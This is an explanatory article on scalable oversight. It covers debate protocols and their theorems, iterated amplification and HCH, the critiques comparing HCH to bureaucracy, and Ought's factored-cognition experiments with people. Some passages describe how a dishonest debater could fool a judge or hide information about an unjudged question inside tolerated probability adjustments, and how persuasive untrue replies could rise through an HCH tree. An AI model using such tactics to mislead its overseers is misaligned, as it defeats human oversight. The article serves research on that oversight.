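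Under the main theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose splits are stable, can guarantee herself a known minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. Against a dishonest Alice, there is always a Bob who keeps her average reward close to that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her splits are unstable. Unstable splits can therefore make Alice lose a debate in which she is right, but they don't help her win with a wrong answer. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine, so q is assumed to be small.

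If Bob challenged subclaims at random, he would catch a hidden flaw in one debate out of q^d, where d is the number of levels. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates, which is far fewer when the argument is robust. If all of an argument's parts must be true, ρ equals q and the number of debates does not fall.

Whatever the argument, the guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. The proof constructs that response by starting from uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, and the proof shows only that a suitable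 Bob of limited size exists.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, contained a mistake. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed it. The July 2026 version limits each subclaim's individual chance of being wrong.

### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, described a simpler protocol for the same arguments.

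1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and answers each of them. She loses if her answers do not imply the claim.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
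5. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already used to study how many questions a randomized algorithm has to ask. It equals the ρ in stability. Suppose a majority vote of 99 papers decides whether a claim holds, and Alice says that 66 support it. If the majority does not support it, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not, so checking one of them at random exposes a lie at least 17 times in 66. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that only 50 support it, the majority is reversed if even one of them does not, and the sensitivity is 50.

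The difference grows with each level. The table assumes three levels, with 99 subclaims for each claim and the same kind of support throughout.

| What Alice says about the 99 subclaims | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and all are | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |
| A majority must be true, and 50 are | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority must be true, and 66 are | 3.9 | about 1 in 59 |
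| A majority must be true, and all 99 are | 2.0 | about 1 in 8 |

With a limit of 4, Alice would lose immediately in the first two cases. In the third, the tree would have almost a million subclaims at the bottom, and about 180 repetitions would give Bob a 95% chance of catching a lie at least once.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. If her answer is wrong, Bob catches her with a known probability on that question, without adapting to her strategy. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to make training more stable than the Stackelberg equilibrium of the 2025 protocol would.

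Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better while human judgement remains a black box. If every split in the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge and an honest Bob together need on the order of ρ^d human judgements, including those Bob predicts. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, they need at least 58. This lower bound holds even if the judge and Bob can see the whole tree in advance. Opening the black box, as Shamir's proof does, would require reading the code that produces human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

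In 2018 Bob was supposed to know where the lie was, but in this protocol he only needs to understand the structure of the argument well enough to sample from it. He is more like an auditor checking randomly chosen invoices than an opposing lawyer. The newer theorems therefore do little to support the original intuition that a capable opponent will find the flaw.

### One prover and a fallible checker

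An argument robust enough for random checks may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, objected that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and a reason for them to oppose each other. They designed proofs with a single prover that still work when a computation depends on a black box. Such proofs cannot exist for every computation. They cite Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who showed that a verifier must check every answer from the black box if a single wrong one could change the result.

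Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. The first is a computation whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample of about 1/ε answers, or around 20 if ε is 5%. In the general case, the prover first sends checksums of all the answers so that it cannot change them to suit the sample. The second is a black box that is a low-degree polynomial, which needs only one query if the prover runs in polynomial time. A database can take this form, but there is no reason to think that human judgement does. Li and colleagues found that robustness to wrong answers is a special case of low sensitivity. However, Chen and colleagues' computation has to be fixed in advance, while an argument in a debate can develop during the debate.

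In these models, the human answer is correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models the person as a verifier who can make mistakes. The person questions one language model and carries out small checks. They accept the claim after enough checks pass, and reject it if any fails or time runs out. In one example, a conference organizer checks a schedule against requirements chosen at random from a list of J. If the schedule has a conflict, each check finds it with probability at least 1/J, as with an obfuscated argument of J steps.

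Longer reviews catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a schedule has 20 requirements and the organizer gets each check right 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single conflict, the organizer needs 59 checks, and a schedule without conflicts would then pass only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues worked out which review lengths keep both errors acceptably low and showed that several small checks can succeed where one large check is too demanding. Their only experiments used a second language model as the verifier, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

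### What a correct verdict leaves out

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a contract is valid could choose true points that also make one of the parties look dishonest. Holland and colleagues studied this with the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice must state a probability for each step, but she loses a challenge only if she is off by more than a set tolerance. She can adjust her figures within that tolerance to convey information about a hidden question that the judge is not deciding. Each round conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob can limit this, but not prevent it, by looking for persistent deviations over several rounds. Their measure counts information in the transcript whether or not a judge would notice it, so the result is not yet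 evidence that people would be misled.

The theorems also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that this assumption skips the purpose of training, which is to teach the models what the right answers are. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and learn from successive verdicts without seeing the right answers. They constructed cases in which opposing debaters can never learn, while debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make only a fixed number of mistakes.

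Wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes in this model. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k corrupted answers cause about k extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues found cases where a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. For example, 100 wrong verdicts could cause something like 1,000 mistakes when d is 10. They built these worst cases for the proof, so the result does not measure how often real judges and questions behave this way.

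### Questions for experiments

Theorists have used the proof comparison to explain why long debates fail and exactly which arguments can survive, but the arguments people care about may not be among them. In the physics debates that exposed the problem, the honest arguments were long and needed most of their claims to be true, and an argument that needs all 30 of its claims has a sensitivity of 30. The protocols of 2025 and 2026 would therefore probably not have fixed those debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions fall into two groups. For mathematics, where every step matters, debaters could write proofs that a computer checks. For science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence point the same way, they could use prover-estimator debate. Nobody has yet measured how many real questions fit either group.

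Robust arguments also protect only against scattered errors. If a judge holds a mistaken belief that affects most of the 99 papers, checking a random sample will repeat the error instead of exposing it. The 2025 protocol paper lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims.

Their proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will produce one. To find out whether it does, they recommend giving the debaters different roles, unlike in most earlier experiments, and asking the critic for explicit probabilities, which a language model can supply through the probabilities it assigns to its next words. They also suggest updating the critic several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against a critic that has had time to adapt to it.

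## Amplification and the comparison with large organizations

Amplification, like debate, depends on splitting a hard question into easier ones. In debate, an opponent has a reason to point out a bad split, but nobody has that role in the basic form of amplification, so the result depends on how well a person can divide a problem among workers who each see only part of it. Organizations have always had to divide work this way, and both supporters and critics of amplification have used them as evidence.

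### Splitting, answering and distilling

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, describes a person, H, and a series of AI agents, A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on.

1. A[0] learns to imitate H on some task.
2. H receives a harder question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and puts it to a copy of A[0].
3. H reads the reply, puts the next subquestion to another copy, and continues until ready to answer the original question.
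4. A[1] learns to give the same answers as H and the copies together, but directly, without subquestions.
5. H returns to step 2 with copies of A[1], which leads to A[2], and so on. In general, A[n+1] learns to match H working with copies of A[n].

Steps 2 and 3 are amplification, and step 4 is distillation. In a small example from *Capability amplification*, an agent cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. H asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water, and then how much sugar does. The agent answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. After distillation, the next agent can answer the original question immediately, and H can use it for harder ones.

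AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar loop. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network learned to predict the result of the search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no outside measure of success, so the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which H compares two designs for a transit system by asking about their usefulness, costs and risks. Deciding how much risk to accept for a lower price is a value judgement, and they hoped the agent would learn such judgements along with the facts.

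Their version saves human time by training a second model, H', to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. H' then does most of the splitting. Training starts with an agent that answers at random. At first its replies are useless, so H has to work alone and can answer only the easiest questions. The agent learns those answers and can then help H with slightly harder questions, whose answers it learns in turn.

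### Humans Consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano imagined a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this "Humans Consulting HCH", or HCH. The idea of an acronym that contains itself came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later a prominent critic of the proposal.

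HCH is a tree of people. If each person asks b subquestions (the branching) and there are d levels below the top (the depth), the tree contains 1 + b + b² + … + b^d people, so ten subquestions and three levels make 1,111 people. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculated how many people an agent imitates if A[0] is useless and H always consults two copies. A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates 2^n − 1, which would be about 10^30 people after 100 rounds.

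In the original version, each copy communicates only with the copy that asked it a question and the copies it asks. Christiano later preferred a version, sometimes called strong HCH, in which copies can also contact each other directly and use a shared memory.

Nobody could run HCH, but *Capability amplification* argues that if amplification and distillation worked perfectly, repeating them would lead towards a fixed point very similar to it. If no arrangement of copies of H could do a task, no amount of repetition would produce an agent that can. This is why people argue about whether HCH would work as an organization, even though the trained agent is a single model. Christiano and colleagues described the hierarchy as an artifact of training, which the agent need not reproduce when it answers.

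### Recursion and debate

Amplification reaches PSPACE by the same kind of halving as debate, even if H only follows a simple fixed procedure. Suppose H knows what a computation's memory contains at the start and has to find out what it contains after 2^100 steps. H asks one copy what the memory will contain after 2^99 steps, then gives the reply to a second copy and asks what the memory will contain another 2^99 steps later. Each copy splits its own question in the same way, until after 100 levels the question concerns a single step. Neither H nor any copy has to look at more than three snapshots of the memory.

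A computation with polynomial memory either stops within exponentially many steps or repeats itself forever, so a polynomial number of halvings is enough. Amplification cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that debate cannot.

At each step, amplification has to work through both halves of the computation, while a debate follows only one. Carried out in full, amplification would end in 2^100 separate questions. Distillation avoids this, because once an agent can predict the memory after 2^50 steps, H needs only two copies of the agent to predict the memory after 2^51. But the agent has to learn each level almost perfectly.

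Irving and colleagues matched the parts of debate with those of amplification. They divided the work in amplification among three models: an Answerer, a Questioner that proposes subquestions, and a Checker that combines the replies.

| Model in amplification | What it learns from | Closest part of debate | What that part learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | The combined answers | One debater | Winning and losing debates |
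| Questioner | Subquestions that a person asked | The other debater | Winning and losing debates |
| Checker | A person's way of combining replies | The judge | Human verdicts on whole debates |

The main difference, shown in the second row, is that a Questioner that imitates a person can only ask questions a person would think of, while a debater can find objections that no person would. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage of debate when there are many possible subquestions. If H can only compare two vacation destinations at a time, amplification needs about ten levels to find the best of 1,000, whereas a debate needs two statements. To remove this disadvantage, they suggested training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, so that it would act as an opponent.

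Christiano and colleagues pointed out another difference. In amplification, an independent copy answers each subquestion, while in debate the debater who answers has a position on the main question to defend. An independent copy has no motive to slant its answer, but it also has no motive to notice that the question was a bad one.

### Five problems with known answers

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training loop is stable without an outside measure of success to guide it. They chose five problems with known solutions and replaced H with a hand-written program that split each question by a fixed rule.

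| Task | What the agent has to work out | How H splits the question | Times the experiment called on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle | Half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition and work out the two variables in it | 6,000 |
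| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a point's group | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about it | 20,000 |

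The experiments compared the amplified agent with an agent of the same kind that learned from correct answers. On all five tasks, the amplified agent did about as well without ever seeing a correct answer to a full question. It needed at most modestly more training steps, and about twice as much computation for each question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, far more than an expert could provide. The amplified agent consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times, because a rule for splitting a problem is much easier to learn than a way of solving it.

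In the shuffling task, H can work out two or three repeats alone. With an agent that has learned those, H can work out four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and the fifth level covers 32 to 63. Each level depends on correct replies from the one below, so errors could build up. With two subquestions per question, an agent that is right 99% of the time at the lowest level would be right only about 85% of the time at the fifth if the errors simply multiplied. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall only slightly from one level to the next, but five levels is far fewer than the 100 in the calculation above.

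In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei explained that they pretended not to know the direct solutions and aimed to match ordinary training with less information. They had not yet used real people, who would split questions inconsistently and make mistakes. The results are good evidence that the amplification loop can learn if the questions are split well.

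### From collaboration to bureaucracy

Christiano's earliest comparison with organized work is in *Capability amplification*, which considers how copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for only a day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any copy to understand the theory, in which case the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and that ordinary ways of collaborating mostly did not address the problem.

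By 2018, supporters were citing organizations as a reason for optimism about amplification. Cotra argued that AI assistants should help a person in the same way that a large team helps a chief executive, who can produce far more in a day with the team than alone. Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison with a team later that year.

An early comparison of amplification with a bureaucracy, though perhaps not the first, came from Yudkowsky, who meant it as criticism. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he recalled that when he asked Christiano what the unsimplified version would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass each other's phone numbers around, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fitting.

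### What organization theory says about divided work

Researchers had studied the division of work for decades before anyone proposed amplification. In 1947 Herbert Simon argued that a person can consider only a few options and a few of their consequences, a limit he later called bounded rationality. In his account, organizations make up for this limit by giving each member a narrower decision and a goal to take for granted.

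Simon illustrated in 1962 when dividing work helps, using two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. An unfinished piece falls apart whenever the phone rings. One watchmaker assembles the whole watch at once, and the other first builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing as each part is added, the first completes a watch in about one attempt in 23,000, while the second completes a unit in about nine attempts out of ten. Dividing work therefore helps when the pieces are stable on their own and depend on each other only weakly. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, and amplification can only handle questions that have the same property.

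Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why companies exist when people could buy each other's services. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, and that a company avoids some of them. But as a company grows, its managers become worse at directing its activities, which adds costs of its own. It stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

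Oliver Williamson modelled one of these problems in 1967 as a loss of control at each level of a hierarchy. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, about 35% of the original intention remains after ten levels and less than 0.01% after 100. For half of it to remain after 100 levels, each level would have to preserve more than 99.3%.

Extra workers can also check each other. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* discusses the work of Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who modelled organizations as different ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, everyone must approve a plan. In what they called a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and in a committee a set number of members must agree. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and reviewers err independently.

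| Arrangement | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |
| Committee of three, majority vote | 90% | 22% |

Only the committee does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of plan, and larger committees do better still. But if all the reviewers make the same mistakes, every arrangement does exactly as well as one reviewer. This matters for amplification because copies of one person or one model may fall anywhere between these extremes.

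### Yudkowsky's challenges and Christiano's answers

Yudkowsky mainly objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not behave well. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room produces sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person's tastes could not affect what the room orders in a restaurant. Similarly, if a million copies carry out a plan that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot guide it.

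Christiano answered that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. In his view, harmful behavior comes from specific pressures that optimize a system for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them into a more capable system without introducing those pressures, and repeat the process. He agreed that badly combined agents could still carry out harmful optimization, in which case amplification would fail.

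Yudkowsky also asked how the copies could reach an idea that has no simple metaphor. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus. He supposed that each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then disappears. He could imagine such copies inventing the method only by blindly running a program, like a dog trained to operate a computer. He doubted that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel. Christiano suggested running the experiment on simpler tasks, because machine learning in 2018 could not invent new algorithms. He thought the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up.

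Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed more about imitation. Yudkowsky found it exciting that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. Ordinary training rewards any program that passes a test, including one that solves a Rubik's Cube while also sending hidden radio signals. But he thought that an AI capable of exact imitation would already be dangerously powerful, and that an inexact imitation might lose the guarantee. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was not plausible. He relied instead on a stronger overseer with some insight into the agent's reasoning, and on ways of finding situations where the agent behaves badly. If either turned out to be impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

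Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also discussed the loss of purpose in a long chain. Zhu imagined a company that wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents proposes increasing views, and another group does this by counting every view three times. Zhu accepted that an instruction passed down through 100 layers could arrive badly distorted, as Williamson's model predicts. The proposed remedy was to train agents to be cautious and to ask the level above when they are unsure what it wants. Zhu described preserving good behavior through amplification as an open problem. The remedy also depends on agents knowing when they have misunderstood, which the group that counted views three times failed to recognize.

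### Would HCH fail as bureaucracies do?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth published a harsh critique of supervising AI by splitting up problems. He admitted that it was one-sided and reflected his intuitions, not his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, compared debate to an extremely long jury trial, and expected both to fail as real bureaucracies and jury trials do.

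Wentworth thought that most people in bureaucracies are decent and try to help, so he did not blame selfishness. He had seen coordination problems even in startups of about twenty people who shared a goal. One cause, he thought, is that people rarely find a way to split a new problem so that the parts fit together. For example, a business owner who knows contract law usually gets a better contract than one who has to explain the business to a lawyer. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. He thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

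Another cause is poor credit assignment, where people cannot tell whose work was good. Someone who knows nothing about a field may not be able to tell an expert from a convincing fake, or to pick someone who can. Asking more copies of that person does not help, because each knows just as little. Wentworth concluded that some thinking cannot be delegated.

He also worried about which replies would reach the top of the tree. Suppose that, instead of answering its question, a copy far down argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above passes the reply on. In a tree of a billion copies, a reply that one copy in a million would write appears about a thousand times. Even if every copy does its honest best, the replies that reach the top would be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

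Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely about AI safety, thought Wentworth had generalized too quickly from real institutions to HCH. People in a company have different interests, even when they want to help, while copies of one person share the same interests. Workers are also expensive, so companies employ as few coordinators as they can, while HCH has unlimited free labor. Dai argued that economic theories of the company depend on conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiency they explain would disappear without those conflicts. For example, workers with shared goals would not distort the record to claim more credit.

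Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while developers who reuse one model for every position need to work out a sophisticated procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this argument but said that supporters should then make it central to their proposals and test it on people. Shah also thought that a tree of 2^100 copies might use strategies that no human organization could. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that a sudden improvement at enormous sizes was only a possibility.

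A further reply was that HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking. It might look more like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches, criticizing each other and often failing. Copies could refer back to the original question whenever they were unsure what it meant. A careful H would then be more likely to admit ignorance than to give a confident wrong answer. Wentworth answered that H has to know what needs checking. If H has overlooked a danger, the tree's output won't reveal it, and asking copies which dangers H has overlooked only moves the same problem down a level.

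Part of the disagreement was about prices. Dai saw them mainly as a way of dealing with conflicting interests, but Wentworth argued that they also carry information that even people with a shared goal need. Another participant supported Wentworth with the example of a group house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They then agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of an outing and pay the house in proportion, which ended most of the negotiations. Dai replied that hours of detailed work may not matter in a tree with unlimited free labor.

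Economic theory supports each of them in part. In 1972 Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published a theory of teams whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. Such teams make worse decisions than one person who knew everything would, because communication is limited. This result counts against Dai's claim that the theory needs conflicting interests, and against Wentworth's remark that economists had neglected the case where interests don't conflict. Free labor would remove some of the costs in such a theory, but each copy would still have limited time to read what the others wrote.

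### What would have to be true

Real organizations differ from HCH in several ways at once, so their failures alone cannot settle the dispute. Each difference helps amplification only under certain conditions.

| How HCH differs from a real organization | It helps if | It does not help if |
|---|---|---|
| All workers have the same values | Organizations fail mainly because of conflicting interests | They fail mainly because the information needed for a decision is scattered |
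| Labor costs almost nothing | H can recognize a good answer or a good check | H does not know what to look for |
| All workers are copies | One good procedure suits every copy | The copies have the same blind spots and believe the same bad arguments |
| The tree can be enormous | Extra copies mostly find errors | Extra copies mostly produce persuasive messages |
| Each worker has little time and context | Important problems split into parts that stand alone | Important problems need a lot of knowledge in one head |

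Dai's replies are strongest on the first two rows, though he said he was quite skeptical of HCH himself. Wentworth's evidence on those rows came mostly from his own jobs, where decent people still had somewhat different interests and limited time. The third row can favor either side, because the similarity between copies that prevents office politics also makes their votes and reviews less useful. The last row counts against amplification, because strong HCH gives copies more ways to share what they know but gives no copy more time to understand it.

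Despite his attack, Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, mainly because they would not use very many copies. He would also be much more optimistic about a simulated society with small teams, forums and bounties, especially if it could run experiments. Shah was also optimistic about a group of his own copies, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and improve it.

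Amplification also needs less from the organization than HCH does. As Christiano and colleagues pointed out, a group only 10% better than a single copy is enough to train on. If such gains compounded, 24 rounds would produce almost a tenfold improvement. A clumsy organization would therefore be good enough, as long as it kept outperforming its individual members. The danger is that it stops doing so at some level of difficulty, a barrier that *Capability amplification* calls an obstruction. Wentworth's argument requires an obstruction somewhere below the problems that matter most, while Christiano's proposal requires that there is none.

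Researchers can look for obstructions by giving cooperative people a hard problem, showing each person only a small part of it, and comparing the group's result with what one of them achieves alone. Before the dispute between Wentworth and Shah, the non-profit Ought had programmers solve problems in short turns, passing their notes along. Wentworth said the poor results confirmed his view, while Shah had predicted them and blamed the short turns and the lack of an agreed procedure.

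## Experiments that split thinking among people

Most of the evidence on whether cooperative people can solve hard problems in small pieces comes from the non-profit Ought. In its Factored Cognition project, Ought (2018) asked whether difficult questions can be split among "individual agents who don't know the big picture". Ought used people because language models could not yet do the work. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 learned to break down questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh, but its steps matched a person's only 15% of the time.

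### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

In 2018 Ought built Mosaic, a web app for answering questions in a tree like HCH, but with different people in place of copies of one person. A participant opens a workspace that shows one question, and either answers it or writes subquestions. The app passes the subquestions to other people, who do not see the rest of the tree, and later returns their replies. Each workspace has a time budget, and a participant who writes a subquestion gives it part of the remaining time. The experimenters can also limit how many characters go in and out of a workspace.

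Late that year Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

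The short time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on reading and writing, such as 400 characters per workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. Oracles directly answered the subquestions that Ought was confident people could split up, and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. Trees with oracles finish sooner, but a success then depends partly on whether the experimenters correctly guessed which parts were easy to split up.

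Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more time and practice, but suspected that such questions did not test the hardest part of the problem.

Splitting a task among people works much better when the rules are exact. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program that stores the steps a person takes to answer a question and reuses them. After someone used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, it could evaluate any other expression without help. This illustrates the theoretical point that a person following a simple fixed procedure can carry out a long computation by delegating, but nobody has a comparable procedure for understanding a passage of text.

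### Ten minutes each

Mosaic requires people to split a question into a tree. Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay in the fall of 2018 to see what people would do without that rule, and he and Owain Evans described it in 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

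The first player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Each later player picked up from there for another ten minutes, until somebody found the correct answer, which the website could confirm. One of these players working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

About 100 volunteer programmers, working in relay, took 281 turns on 40 problems, or roughly 47 hours of work, and solved four. The 10% success rate is low partly because each problem got little work. The average was seven turns, or 70 minutes, which is less than the harder problems take one person, and 15 problems got fewer than five turns. Nobody measured how long the same people took on the same problems alone, so the results do not show how much slower the relay was.

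The longest relay passed through 41 players, almost seven hours of work, without reaching the answer. One line of the code was wrong, and no player could find it in ten minutes. In other relays, the notes slowed players down. One player recalled a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no next step, and said that reading sometimes took the whole turn.

The same player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That job fits into ten minutes and requires no understanding of the rest of the problem, like the ten-part units in Simon's story of the watchmakers. Players needed several turns to learn to leave the problem in good order for the next person instead of getting as far as possible themselves.

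Ought warned against blaming every failure on the relay format, since some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone. The successes are also ambiguous, because some may not have come from dividing the work. On one of the solved problems, players built quickly on each other's work. But a participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

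### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to split up tasks to asking them to split up the evaluation of finished answers. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might choose the better of two proposed lists.

Ought saw no point in rebuilding abilities that experts or trained models already had, as long as someone could evaluate what they produced. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task produced enormous trees of subquestions, and the remedies Ought considered already led towards evaluation. If oracles answer most subquestions, and an adversary chooses which part of the tree to explore to look for a failure, the experiment mostly tests the oracles' answers.

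The remaining reason concerned training. A person who demonstrates how to split a question shows a model what to do, but not how bad each departure from the demonstration is, which a model needs if it cannot imitate the person exactly. A judgement that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a reward. With this change, Ought moved from amplification towards debate, and its next experiment combined the two.

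1. A judge receives a question about a music review from the website Pitchfork, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review.
2. Two experts who can read all of it propose different answers. One is honest, and the other tries to get a wrong answer accepted.
3. The judge can put up to six questions to the experts. They may argue as they like, but cannot misquote the review.
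4. Each question starts a new round, in which a different judge decides which expert's reply is honest by the same method.
5. At the bottom of the tree, a judge has to decide without asking anything.

Ought had expected players to discover good strategies by competing, but many of the players' tactics worked only for this game or for Pitchfork reviews. Christiano and William Saunders proposed always asking the experts which procedure the judge should use, then following it. This moves the difficulty to another judge, who has to choose between an honest procedure and a rigged one.

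Judges also made careless mistakes, so Ought began to consider giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. The trees of subquestions were still too large. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one path through the tree and conceded the rest. A debate uses the same shortcut when it follows a single line of argument. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges reliably picked the honest answer, and it planned to test strategies on single-layer trees.

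### Arguments about movie reviews

The experiment Ought published in January 2020 used smaller trees and fixed arguments, with no questions from the judges. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim in two forms. In a tree of depth 1, quotes from the review supported the claim directly, while in a tree of depth 2, they supported subclaims, which supported the claim. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

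Participants who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step, and the experimenters combined their estimates. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole argument failed. Some people judged several steps of the same tree because there were few participants, but Ought discarded the judgments of those who said they already knew too much.

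Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 that had enough judgments for every step. These 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, received 2,722 judgments in total. A tree of depth 2 had about four steps on average. As a baseline, called depth 0, some participants saw only the claim. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, which suggests that the wording did not give away the answers.

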